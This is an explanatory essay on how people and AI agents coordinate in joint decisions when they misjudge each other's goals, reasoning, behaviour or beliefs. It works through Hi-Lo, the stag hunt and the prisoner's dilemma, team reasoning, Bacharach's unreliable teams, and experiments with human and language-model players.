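# Coordination in mixed human and AI groups whose members misjudge each other

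## Joint decisions and mistaken models of other members

A mixed group is a set of people and AI agents who make joint decisions, meaning that their separate choices together determine one outcome for all of them. For example, the choices of an office team and its scheduling assistant determine when a meeting happens, or whether it happens at all, and the choices of drivers and driverless cars determine how they share a junction. Such groups can fail because their members want different things, but they can also fail when all members want the same thing and some misjudge the others.

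*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment on how the make-up of a group affects agreement. People and language-model agents (programs run by the kind of text-generating model behind a chatbot) played repeated description games in which shared conventions could form, and the experimenters varied the proportion of agents. A few agents helped the people agree by adapting to human-like conventions. With more agents, agreement became unstable because neither side fully adapted to the other. At high proportions, strong agreement returned, but around norms the agents had created. Experiments on real groups are still fairly rare. According to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), most of what researchers know about cooperation between people and AI comes from studies of one person interacting with one machine.

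Each member of a group acts on a model of the other members, that is, beliefs about their goals, reasoning, likely behaviour and own beliefs. For an AI agent, "belief" can mean only the estimate that would explain its choices. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), a study of games among language-model agents, notes that a formula can describe how the agents respond to the cooperation they observe without establishing that they hold such an estimate internally.

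### Three games

Game theorists show joint decisions in payoff tables. The rows are one player's options and the columns are the other's. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's. The two players choose without seeing each other's choice.

The simplest of the three games is Hi-Lo. Both players gain by matching, and one match is better for both.

| Hi-Lo | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
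| **High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Standard theory assumes best-reply reasoning, in which a player chooses the action that best serves her own goal, given what she expects the others to do. A combination of choices is a Nash equilibrium if each choice is a best reply to the others, so that no player can gain by changing hers alone. Hi-Lo has two equilibria, one in which both players choose High and one in which both choose Low. This is a problem for the theory because High is the best reply only for a player who expects the other to choose High, and the other player is in the same position. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, call this a vicious circle.

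Virtually all people who play Hi-Lo choose High, and team reasoning grew out of the attempt to explain why. In team reasoning, a member asks which combination of actions is best for the group and then does her own part in it. Gold and Colman reject another argument for High, which assumes that the other player is equally likely to choose either option, so that High is worth 1 on average and Low only a half. They point out that the other player is a reasoner too. If the argument were sound, she would follow it and choose High for certain, which contradicts the even odds it started from.

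The stag hunt adds risk. In Rousseau's story, hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any of them can catch a rabbit alone. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) gives the game these payoffs.

| Stag hunt | Stag | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Rabbit** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

As before, both matches are equilibria and one is better for both players. But hunting the rabbit guarantees a player 3, while hunting the stag may leave them with nothing. Skyrms finds the same structure in Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, where the worst outcome for either is to row alone.

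In the prisoner's dilemma the trouble is of another kind. Gold and Colman use the conventional numbers:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does (5 against 3 if she cooperates, 1 against 0 if she defects). Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, though both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

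*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that each strategy in a Nash equilibrium implicitly contains a correct prediction of the other players' behaviour. To justify such predictions, theorists usually assume common knowledge of the payoffs and of everyone's rationality, meaning that everyone knows these facts, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. This is a stronger condition than everyone knowing the facts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each thinks that she alone knows. When one student mentions it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge and the students can act on it together.

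Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, shows that common knowledge of rationality does not imply that the players of a stag hunt will choose the stag. Each player will do whatever is best given her expectations, but common knowledge of rationality does not determine what those expectations should be.

### Four ways to be wrong about a member

A *goal error* is a false belief about what another member wants or is rewarded for. Suppose a driver believes her navigation app is finding her fastest route, when its operator has set it to spread traffic across the town. She will misread every detour it proposes. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* gives an example with two researchers, one of whom is happy to work on either of two problems as long as they work together. She does not know that her colleague firmly prefers the first problem and would like to work on it with her, so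 she picks the second, and both end up worse off.

A *reasoning error* is a false belief about how another member decides, such as whether it acts for itself or for the group. For example, a team wants to meet this week and has an AI assistant that can reserve rooms. One colleague thinks the assistant will wait to see what each person does and then fit in, so she books a time herself. The assistant instead works out which time suits the whole team and books that. The two times differ, so the team has two meetings. She was right that they all shared a goal, but wrong about how the assistant would decide.

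A *behaviour error* is a false prediction of what another member will do, whatever that member's goals. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* reports that driverless cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles struggled with the assertiveness of human drivers, even when it was as slight as inching forward at an intersection. People could easily make the converse mistake. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compares groups of language models with groups of people on a task in which human groups settle into stable patterns of adjustment. The models were more inclined to change their choices, and they coordinated differently even where their scores matched the human ones. No group in that comparison was mixed, but a person who joined such models and expected them to keep their choices would predict their behaviour badly.

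The remaining error is the *second-order error*, a false belief about what another member believes about oneself. For example, a pedestrian steps off the kerb because she thinks the driverless car has registered her as about to cross, when its software has classed her as standing still. Such errors matter because coordination often depends on what others expect. In an example of Thomas Schelling's, a couple who lose each other in a department store must each guess where the other expects to find them, because guessing where the other would like to be does little good.

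*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports something close to a second-order error in laboratory experiments. Participants faced a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a person can take a guaranteed reward or forgo it, and forgoing it pays off only if a predictor foresaw that choice. People gave up the guaranteed reward more often when the predictor was an AI than when it was a random device, and they believed that the AI, but not the device, could predict their choices. In a later study with 201 people, the AI made the same prediction in all five rounds. The share of people who gave up the reward held steady when the AI always predicted that they would, and fell when it always predicted that they would not. Because the prediction was the same whoever the participant was, anyone who thought the AI had read her in particular was wrong about what it "believed"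 about her. Participants who went along with the prediction also made it look accurate.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* divides what an agent has to understand into the world, behaviour, preferences and recursive beliefs (beliefs about beliefs). The last three correspond fairly well to behaviour, goal and second-order errors. The scheme has no separate category for reasoning errors, but it needs one once some members may be acting for the group while others act for themselves. The four kinds of error also overlap in practice, since a mistake about goals or reasoning usually shows up as a wrong prediction of behaviour.

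These errors are different from conflicts of interest. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) separates miscoordination, where agents with the same objective fail to achieve it, from conflict, where agents with different objectives fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. Two agents who each want to win a single prize do not have the same objective in this sense, but two who win or lose it as a team do. A rough test for telling error from conflict is whether true beliefs would change anyone's choice. In the prisoner's dilemma above they would not, at least for players who reason by best reply, because defecting is the best reply to whatever the other player does. In the stag hunt, true beliefs may change both players' choices. Many real cases contain some of both problems. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* counts 144 distinct games for two players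 with two options each, classified only by how the players rank the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

Agents can fail to coordinate even when their goals do not conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a simulation in which two language models had to clear a path for emergency vehicles. Unspecialised models failed in 2 of 40 runs. The experimenters then trained one model on American conventions, under which drivers pull over to the right, and the other on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. This pair failed in 31 of 40 runs. The test involved no people and used old models (versions of GPT-3.5), but the failure came from clashing conventions, and making each model better at following its own would not fix it.

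Disagreement about facts is different from having a mistaken model of another member. Suppose that a person thinks there is a stag in the wood and her AI partner estimates that there is none. If she knows its estimate, she can predict that it will go for the rabbit. Her model of her partner is correct, and the two need evidence about the wood. If she does not know its estimate, she also makes a behaviour error by mispredicting what it will do.

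### The stag hunt with numbers

If a person or an AI agent with the payoffs above believes the other will hunt stag with probability *p*, hunting stag is worth 4*p* on average, because a lone stag hunter gets nothing. The rabbit is worth 3 for certain, so stag is the best reply only if *p* is above 0.75. In Gold's general rule, *p* must exceed (*r* − *q*)/(*s* − *q*), where *s* is the payoff from a joint stag hunt, *r* from a rabbit and *q* from a lone stag hunt. The 0.75 threshold is high enough that someone who thinks the other equally likely to hunt stag or rabbit will take the rabbit, as Skyrms notes. In Hi-Lo, the same calculation favours High once the probability that the other chooses High passes one third, so even fairly serious doubts about the other don't change the best choice.

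Now suppose that both members would hunt stag if they were sure the other would, but each puts the probability of that, *p*, at 0.6. Each then expects 2.4 from hunting stag, so both take the rabbit and get 3, when they could have had 4.

It is slightly tricky to say what the mistake was. As a forecast of what the other would actually do, 0.6 was too high, since the other took the rabbit. The mistake lies further back, in the grounds for doubt. Perhaps the person suspects that the AI's designers have made it play safe regardless, and the AI's estimate of her allows for a similar streak of caution. Both suspicions are false. But setting the person right about the AI would not be enough to rescue the hunt. She would know that it goes for the stag when it is confident enough in its partner, and she would then have to ask how confident it is in her. If she knows that the answer is 0.6, the rabbit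 is still her best reply. If she imagines that the answer is 0.9, she has swapped one error for a second-order error, and she hunts alone and gets nothing. (Nor will the outcome correct them: each has just watched the other take the rabbit, which is one reason why such errors last.)

Larger groups make this worse if everyone has to take part, because, as Skyrms puts it, the problem of trust is multiplied. If each of three members independently hunts stag with probability *p*, the chance that a hunter is joined by both of the others is *p*². The condition becomes *p*² > 0.75, so *p* must exceed about 0.87. Members who expect each other to hunt stag with probability 0.8 would hunt stag as a pair but rabbits as a trio. For ten members, *p* must exceed about 0.97. Hume thought that two neighbours might agree to drain a meadow but that a thousand never could. With these payoffs, each of the thousand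 would have to cooperate with probability above 0.9997.

This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the other two members choose independently. If they are copies of the same AI model and always choose alike, the chance that both hunt stag is just *p*, and the threshold drops back to 0.75. The second is that the hunt needs everybody. *Be Careful Who You Trust* uses a more general stag hunt, which succeeds if at least some fixed number of players choose stag. As long as that number is two or more, all-stag and all-rabbit are both equilibria. If two hunters out of three are enough, a member needs only one of the other two to hunt stag. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − *p*)², which is above 0.75 whenever *p* is above 0.5. Three members who each put *p* at 0.6 would therefore all hunt stag, although the two-player hunt failed at the same estimate.

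More accurate beliefs do not always leave a group better off. In the pair above, the person might be convinced that the AI's designers have fixed it to hunt stag every time, while the AI bases its estimate of her on records of people far more trusting than she is. Both are wrong, but if each now puts *p* at 0.9, each expects 3.6 from hunting stag, so both hunt it and get 4. Gold calls a shared expectation of stag "self-fulfilling", and here the prediction comes true although the grounds for it were false. Removing only one member's pessimism can do harm. If the person is at 0.9 and the AI is still at 0.6, she gets 0 and it gets 3, which is worse for the pair than if both had stayed pessimistic.

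A related result holds for a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat for a known number of rounds. Both will defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. But it extends that far only if each player knows the length of the game, knows that the other knows it, and so on, for at least as many levels as there are rounds. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* observes that with fewer levels of mutual knowledge, the argument cannot fully unravel cooperation, so two players who know less about each other may keep cooperating where better-informed players would defect from the first round.

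## Team reasoning when everyone knows who is on the team

All the mistakes described above affect coordination through a member's estimate of what the others will do. Best-reply reasoning requires such an estimate even in Hi-Lo, where the players want exactly the same thing and neither has misjudged the other. Each player's estimate depends on the other's, which creates the vicious circle described earlier. Gold and Sugden (2006), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, point out that rational players will both choose High if they expect each other to, but the same is true of Low.

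Even when the stakes are raised, common knowledge of rationality does not guarantee that both players will choose the better option. *What Is Team Reasoning?*, a set of lecture notes from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, quotes a version by the game theorist Michael Bacharach in which two people each get £100 if both click on A, £1 if both click on B and nothing otherwise. A is the best reply as long as the other person clicks on it with a probability above 1 in 101. Nobody would seriously doubt that the probability is that high, but common knowledge of rationality does not imply it.

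### The argument, premise by premise

Gold and Sugden start from a familiar argument. I must choose left or right, I know what each will lead to, and I prefer what left leads to, so I should choose left. They then replace "I" with "we". We must choose one of four combinations (both left, both right, or one of each in either order), we know what each will lead to, and we most want the outcome of both choosing left, so we should both choose left. They argue that anyone who accepts the first argument should accept the second, unless she thinks the idea of a group as an agent is incoherent.

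The second argument ends with what *we* should do, but only individual members can act, so Gold and Sugden restate it from the viewpoint of one member. Let *S* be the set of people whose choices fix the outcome, and let *U* be a function that gives every outcome a number for how much the group wants it. The premises are then:

1. I belong to *S*.
2. Everyone in *S* identifies with *S*, and this is common knowledge among them.
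3. Everyone in *S* wants *U* to be as high as possible, and this too is common knowledge.
4. One combination of actions, *A*, gives a higher *U* than any other, and this is also common knowledge.

Each member concludes that she should do her own part in *A*.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Gold and Sugden use "identifying with a group" to mean thinking of it as a single agent with a single objective. Liking the other members is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. The common knowledge is easiest to picture as an open meeting where someone reads out each premise and everyone present agrees to it. The members could then go to separate rooms and each would still reach the same conclusion.

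Premise 4 requires a single best combination. If a couple can meet at either of two equally good entrances, they can't use the argument to choose one and need some other way to decide.

Together, the premises rule out the errors that make joint decisions fail. No member is wrong about how the others decide (premise 2) or what they want (premise 3), and common knowledge also rules out mistakes about what they believe. A member who doubts that the others will act for the group, or who is wrong about the group's goal, cannot use the argument as it stands.

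One objection is that only individual minds want and choose, so "we want" is mysterious. Gold and Sugden reply that the member's version needs only individual minds, since each person accepts the premises for herself and forms her own intention. They don't claim that the group is a separate being, and on their account two strangers who push a car together can be team reasoners. An AI agent could satisfy premise 2 in a similarly modest sense, if "we are choosing together" best explains its choices.

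### Applying it to the three games

In Hi-Lo, the group does best if both players choose High, so each chooses High. This reasoning is not circular, because a player can see which of the four combinations is best without first predicting the other's choice. She can then use the same argument to predict what the other will choose.

For the stag hunt, Gold assumes that the group's payoff rises with the payoffs of its members. If *U* is simply their sum, then with the payoffs used earlier a joint stag hunt scores 8, two rabbits score 6 and a lone stag hunter with a rabbit-hunting partner scores 3. Each member should therefore hunt stag. The threshold of 0.75 is irrelevant here only because premise 2 removes the doubt that made it matter. Gold mentions a counter-argument, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten formalised, that rational hunters will prefer the rabbit because it never leaves them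 hungry. If all the premises hold, however, hunting stag carries no risk of going hungry.

The prisoner's dilemma needs one more assumption, that the group prefers mutual cooperation to an outcome in which one member exploits the other. With the payoffs above this is reasonable, because mutual cooperation totals 6, one-sided defection 5 and mutual defection 2. Had the lone defector's payoff been 7, there would have been two best totals, one for each way round, and premise 4 would have failed. (Most theorists would not count that game as a prisoner's dilemma, for this sort of reason.)

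Here team reasoning supports cooperation and best-reply reasoning supports defection. Gold and Sugden regard both arguments as valid. A player cannot use both at once, because the agent is the pair in the first and the player alone in the second. She may feel pulled both ways, but she cannot decide whose goal to start from by reasoning about how best to reach a goal. So the argument for cooperation does not show that defectors are irrational. Gold and Sugden report that typically 40 to 50 per cent of people cooperate in experiments where they play the game once, anonymously and for money. Some of these cooperators may be team reasoners, but they may also just be generous.

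### Why caring about the others is not enough

Standard game theory can account for generosity by including what happens to other people in a player's preferences. She then does whatever she most prefers, given what she expects them to do. Suppose that both players in Hi-Lo care about the other's payoff as much as their own. A match on High is then worth 4 to each of them, a match on Low 2, and a mismatch nothing. These values are double the original ones, so the threshold is still one third and the problem is unchanged. Caring only about the other's payoff would not help either, since the two payoffs in Hi-Lo are always equal.

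The same calculation works for the other games. In the table, *p* is the probability that the other player chooses High or stag.

| Game | Best reply, caring only for oneself | Best reply, caring equally for both | Team reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Lo | High if *p* is above 1/3 | High if *p* is above 1/3 | High |
| Stag hunt | Stag if *p* is above 0.75 | Stag if *p* is above 0.375 | Stag |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |

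Caring about the other player solves this prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating then gives the higher total whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, it halves how confident a hunter needs to be that the other will hunt stag, but some confidence is still necessary. It doesn't help in Hi-Lo. An AI agent designed to value its users' interests as highly as they do has the same problem: it wants the right outcome, but it and its users must each still settle which action to choose.

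The prisoner's dilemma is a poor test for team reasoning, because kindness produces the same choices. Pure coordination games, in which the players' payoffs never differ, are a better test.

### Experiments with people

Plain Hi-Lo is no use either, although people are very good at it. Gold and Sugden cite an experiment in which 56 students played two versions, one where High paid ten times as much as Low and one where the ratio was only 10 to 9. In both, 54 students chose High.

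A rival account, cognitive hierarchy theory, also predicts that people will choose High in Hi-Lo. It assumes that people think different numbers of steps ahead, and that each player believes she is one step ahead of the others. In its simplest form, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 player, and so on. A level-1 player in Hi-Lo expects even odds that the other player will choose High or Low, so she chooses High, and players at every higher level do the same in reply. The even-odds argument failed earlier as a justification for High, but it may still describe what people do if they underrate each other. Gold and Sugden accept that theories of imperfect rationality can predict High, but find it unsatisfactory that these theories need a flaw in people's reasoning to explain their success at such a simple game.

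Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022), in *Testing team reasoning*, used games in which team reasoning and level-k reasoning can predict different choices. In an example of Schelling's, each player chooses one of four cards, three marked 10 and one marked 9. Both receive the number on the card if they choose the same card, and nothing otherwise. The players see the cards in different orders and cannot tell the three tens apart. A level-1 player thinks that the other is equally likely to choose any card, so she takes a ten, which is worth 2.5 to her on average, rather than the nine, which is worth 2.25. A level-2 player expects that and also takes a ten. But two players who each take a ten have only a one in three chance of choosing the same card, so they get 3.3 each on average. A team reasoner looks for the best rule for the pair and chooses the nine because there is only one, so two team reasoners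 get 9 each.

Thom and colleagues tested whether people who feel closer to their partners choose more like team reasoners. In the first experiment, 632 British and American students went through ten sets of cards online, with anonymous partners and no feedback. Some were given several treatments meant to make them think of themselves and their partner as "we". They counted words such as "us" and "our" in a passage, had a partner of the same nationality and political preference, and shared one lottery that could treble both players' winnings. Afterwards, everyone rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing from a series of pairs of circles.

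The treatments did not clearly increase closeness, which averaged 3.28 with them and 3.12 without, a difference that could easily be chance. They did not change choices either. Across all participants, though, those who felt closer tended to make more choices consistent with team reasoning. The correlation was 0.18, so closeness accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in those choices.

In the second experiment, 220 people came to a laboratory in pairs of friends and played 20 sets, some with their friend and some with a stranger from the same session. This time closeness was much higher among friends (4.53) than among strangers (2.20), but both made about the same number of team-reasoning choices, roughly 10 out of 20. Closeness was again linked to those choices among strangers (a correlation of 0.25), but not among friends. When Thom and colleagues sorted the participants by their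 overall pattern of choices, 46 per cent of strangers fell into the team-reasoning group, against 21 per cent of friends. Most friends (59 per cent) just chose the highest number.

Their explanation is that friends used what they knew of each other to try to predict what the partner would do. Participants had rated both themselves and their partners on whether they cared more about matching or about winning many points. Friends' choices followed the rating they gave the partner, while strangers' choices did not. But the ratings were inaccurate. Even among friends, participants' ratings of themselves did not correlate positively with their partners' ratings of them. Friends agreed on 4.6 cards out of 20 and strangers on 5.2, a difference too small to be meaningful. Friends seem to have given up a rule that would have worked without any knowledge of the partner, and relied instead on inaccurate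 judgments of each other.

These results give team reasoning modest support. As Thom and colleagues acknowledge, cognitive hierarchy theory can predict the same choices if some players imagine a level-0 player who is drawn to whatever stands out. But it offers no obvious reason to expect closeness to matter among strangers. Thom and colleagues also considered whether people just assume that others will choose as they do. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the treatments in the first experiment made participants see their partners as more similar to themselves without changing what they chose. However, neither experiment shows that identifying with a group causes team reasoning. The circles measure how close one person feels to another, and given Gold and Sugden's definition, it would not be surprising if closeness between friends were different from identifying with a group.

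*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reported two earlier experiments, one of which strongly supported team reasoning while the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. According to *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026), which reused the questions, about 50 people in Amsterdam and about 50 in Nottingham answered 14 questions each, under three instructions. Some simply picked an option, others guessed what a randomly chosen partner would pick, and others tried to choose the same option as a partner who was also trying to match them.

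If people coordinate by thinking about what others are inclined to pick, answers under "coordinate" should look much like answers under "guess". A team reasoner may instead look for a rule that singles out one option, even an option that hardly anyone would pick for its own sake. Agreement can be scored as the chance that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of options, so that random choice scores 1. In Amsterdam the score rose from 1.27 when people guessed to 1.85 when they coordinated, while in Nottingham it rose only from 1.98 to 2.18. From these averages, Amsterdam looks like the experiment that favoured team reasoning.

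Answers to the individual questions support the same conclusion. One question in Nottingham offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Only Ontario is in Canada, but both guessers and coordinators mostly chose Florida, probably because they thought other people would like it. In Amsterdam, people who had to coordinate shifted towards options that lacked a feature all the others had. Cognitive hierarchy theory seems to explain choices better when the options have an everyday appeal that people can count on each other to feel. Team reasoning does better when they have no such appeal, or when following it would leave a pair unable to coordinate, as with the three tens. People may well use both kinds of reasoning.

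### Experiments with language models

Aharon and colleagues put the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 language models. Their main analysis covers seven open-weight models: three Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba and two GPT-oss models from OpenAI. These seven are noticeably less capable than the strongest current systems. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three orders. The models were told that their partner was another language model, whereas people had been told it was another participant. The table gives average agreement for people and for two of the model families.

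| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Llama, Amsterdam | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Qwen, Amsterdam | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| People, Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Llama, Nottingham | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Qwen, Nottingham | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

On these figures, the models coordinate about as well as people or better. Aharon and colleagues conclude that people clearly outperform the models for Nottingham, which is not quite consistent with the Llama average being higher than the human one there. This may be partly because their main comparison pools all seven models, and models from different families agree less with each other.

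The "pick" column is the best evidence on whether the models were team reasoning. When people merely picked, they agreed hardly more often than chance, while the models agreed nearly as much as when they were trying to coordinate. In both families and both cities, more than four fifths of the models' above-chance agreement under "coordinate" was already there under "pick", compared with less than a fifth for people. One would expect this of systems whose similar training has given them similar leanings. On a question about which prize to win, the models even agreed slightly more when picking (2.8) than when trying to coordinate (2.71), while people's agreement rose from 1.46 when picking to 4.33 when coordinating.

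The models' written reasoning does not suggest a search for the best joint rule either. Setting GPT-oss to reason for longer did not improve its coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger version often wrote an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option on its list, which doesn't help when the partner's list is in a different order. But the models were not told that the order varied, and a team reasoner who believed that both players saw the same list might sensibly choose the first option.

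Thom and colleagues' cards would be a sharper test. Two copies of a model that tends to pick high numbers would both choose a ten, but they would choose the same one of the three tens only a third of the time, however similar their training. To do better, they would have to choose the nine when told to match and a ten when told only to pick a card.

Aharon and colleagues also used a game with some conflict of interest. Two players each decide which of them should get each disc on a board. If they agree, that player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Playing against the recorded choices of students, a language model and its opponent together earned about 61 points over ten boards. Pairs of students earned 51, and a simple program that gave every disc to the nearer player earned 66 with its human opponent. The model scored nearly the same when told to maximise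 its own payoff (27.3) as when told to maximise the joint total (29.1). A selfish player who expects the other to give each disc to the nearer player does best by doing the same, so good results in this game can come from either selfish or cooperative reasoning.

Models can score highly with each other and still coordinate poorly with people. On the question about Florida and Ontario, Aharon and colleagues told the models to choose the option most unlike the others. The models then agreed with each other almost as well as people did (2.86 against 2.88), but they agreed on Ontario. A person and a model who each chose as their own kind did would usually have failed to match.

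Aharon and colleagues drew 50 answers from a pool of human and GPT-oss answers and compared them with 50 from people alone. In the "coordinate" condition, agreement in the mixed sample was lower by 0.54 in Amsterdam and by 0.87 in Nottingham. No person played with a model, and the researchers had told the model to expect another model as its partner. When they instead told it that it came from the city in question and that its partner was a person from there, the differences fell to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham.

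## Team reasoning when members misjudge who will act for the group

Gold and Sugden (2007) point out in *Theories of Team Agency* that the argument for team reasoning yields no conclusion unless all the members identify with the group. Members are rarely sure that the others do. Someone who shares a task with a colleague and an AI scheduling assistant may think of the task as the group's, suspect that the colleague is mainly protecting his own schedule, and not know what the assistant is trying to do.

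Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden each changed the theory to deal with doubts about whether others will act for the group. In Bacharach's version, a team reasoner estimates how likely the others are to act for the group, then does whatever is best for the group given that estimate. In Sugden's version, she acts for the group only if she has assurance that the others will too.

### Bacharach's unreliable team

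Bacharach called this situation an unreliable team interaction. Pacuit and Roy (2010), in *Logic, Interaction and Collective Agency*, build one from an ordinary game by adding a list of teams that might form and attaching payoffs to teams rather than to members. Someone who acts only for herself is a team of one, and an ordinary game is the special case in which every team has one member.

On a given occasion, each member acts for exactly one team, which is the member's *type*. Members do not know each other's types, but they share a *prior*, meaning that they all start from the same probabilities for every combination of types. Each team also has a *protocol*, which lists what each of its members does if she turns out to be acting for that team. The protocols are in equilibrium if no team could raise its expected payoff by changing its own while the others keep theirs. (In the full definition,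 members may also receive signals before they choose, but the examples here don't need them.)

Pacuit and Roy use themselves as the example. Each can work hard on their joint project or do the minimum.

| | Work hard | Do the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| **Work hard** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Do the minimum** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The pair's payoff is the average of the two men's payoffs, so it is 3 if both work hard, 2 if one does and 1 if neither does. Each man has a one in three chance of acting for the pair, independently of the other. If he acts for himself, he does the minimum, which gives him a higher payoff whatever the other does. If the pair's protocol is that each man works hard when acting for the pair, both will work hard with probability 1/9, exactly one with probability 4/9 and neither with probability 4/9. The pair's average payoff is then 1.67, compared with 1.33 under a protocol that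 has only one of them work hard and 1 under a protocol that has neither do so. The protocol that both work hard is therefore best for the pair, even though each man will probably do the minimum.

In this example, the best protocol does not depend on how likely the two members are to fail to act for the pair. Each hard worker adds 1 to the pair's average whatever the other does, so hard work would be the best protocol even if the chance of acting for the pair were one in a hundred. The same is true of the earlier prisoner's dilemma if the group's goal is to maximize the total payoff, which is 2, 5 or 6 with zero, one or two cooperators. A team reasoner with that goal will cooperate even if she is almost certain that the other player will defect, taking 5 and leaving her with nothing.

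Bacharach was prepared to accept that team reasoning can leave a person worse off by her own lights. According to Gold, he left open how a group ranks outcomes in which only one side cooperates, and he thought that group identification could explain why members of nationalist movements sacrifice their lives. Sugden, by contrast, thinks that team reasoning should never leave a person worse off by her own lights.

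### How high ω must be

The probability that a player acts for the group starts to matter when the group does worse with one cooperator than with none. In Gold's prisoner's dilemma example, the group's payoff is 1 if both players cooperate, 0 if both defect and *u*, which is below 0, if only one cooperates. Each player has probability ω (omega) of thinking of the decision as the group's and acting for the group, and otherwise defects.

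If the protocol is for both to cooperate, both do so with probability ω², and exactly one does so with probability 2ω(1 − ω). The group's expected payoff is

ω² + 2ω(1 − ω)*u*

If the protocol is for both to defect, the group gets 0 for certain. A protocol under which only one player cooperates can only produce *u* or 0, so it is never the best. Joint cooperation is therefore best when the expression above is at least 0. Dividing by ω and rearranging gives

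ω ≥ 2*u*/(2*u* − 1)

If the group in the earlier prisoner's dilemma judges an outcome by its worst-off member's payoff, mutual cooperation scores 3, mutual defection 1 and one-sided cooperation 0. Rescaling these scores to Gold's units gives a *u* of −0.5 and a threshold of one half. The threshold rises to two thirds when *u* is −1, meaning one-sided cooperation is as bad for the group as mutual cooperation is good, and to six sevenths when *u* is −3.

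The formula also covers the stag hunt, if members who do not act for the group hunt rabbits. With the payoffs used earlier and the total as the group's goal, *u* is −1.5 and ω must be at least 0.75. A self-interested hunter needed the same confidence, and the two thresholds coincide for any payoffs in Gold's stag hunt, as long as the group's goal is the total. So circumspect team reasoning, as Bacharach called his version, does not make people more willing to hunt stag here, but it changes what they need to be confident about. A best-reply hunter has to estimate what the other will choose, which depends on what the other expects her to choose. If both hunters know ω, a team reasoner avoids this circularity, because she only has to estimate whether the other thinks of the hunt as "ours", and that does not depend on anyone's expectations.

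Now suppose the pair is wrong about ω. The numbers from here on are illustrative and assume *u* = −1 unless stated otherwise. A pair that puts ω at 0.8 expects 0.32 from joint cooperation and adopts it. If ω is really 0.5, the pair gets −0.25 on average and would have done better to defect. A pair that puts ω at 0.5 when it is really 0.8 defects and misses out on an expected 0.32.

When both members share the same error, they can lose more through distrust than through overconfidence. This pair can lose at most a third of a point through overconfidence, which happens when ω is really one third. They can lose a full point through distrust, if both would always have acted for the group. But which error can do more damage depends on *u*. At *u* = −3, the pair can lose about 1.3 points through overconfidence and still at most 1 through distrust.

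Larger groups need a higher ω for cooperation to be worthwhile. If three members each get 1 when they all act for the group, −1 when only some do and 0 when none do, the threshold rises to about 0.79. At an ω of 0.7, a pair can expect to gain 0.07 from cooperating, while a trio can expect to lose 0.29. For ten members with the same payoffs, the threshold is about 0.93.

These figures assume, as Gold's derivation does, that members lapse independently. Pacuit and Roy's prior is more flexible because it can give any probability to any combination of types. For example, two copies of one AI agent might always both act for the group or both fail to. Neither would then cooperate without the other, so joint cooperation between them is worthwhile at any ω above zero. If a person joins them, the threshold is two-thirds, the same as for a pair, instead of the 0.79 for a trio whose members lapse independently.

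The value of a plan also depends on when the members calculate it. Pacuit and Roy's equilibrium is explicitly *ex ante*, meaning that the team compares protocols before anyone knows who will act for it. The comparison therefore includes occasions when a member herself lapses and leaves her partner to cooperate alone. But a member asking what "we" should do already knows that she has not lapsed. If she sets those occasions aside, joint cooperation is worth ω − (1 − ω), which is positive once ω exceeds a half. When ω is between a half and two thirds, joint cooperation therefore looks bad in advance but good to a member who can carry it out. The advance view arguably suits the designers of an AI agent, who fix its rule before any occasion arises, better than it suits a person deciding on the spot.

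### Does thinking "we" tell a member what ω is?

Bacharach assumed that anyone who sees the problem as the group's also knows ω. *We-thinking and vacillation between frames* (Smerilli, 2010) quotes his reason, which was that in coming to see a problem as "for us", a person "also gains some sense" of how likely others are to see it that way.

The assumption that others will act for the group if you would is fairly plausible among people who are alike. If the payoffs made you notice the common interest, they probably made the others notice it too. The assumption is much less plausible in a mixed group. An AI agent's willingness to act for the group probably depends on its training and instructions, and a person learns nothing about those from her own reaction to the problem. The AI agent's own disposition is an equally poor guide to hers.

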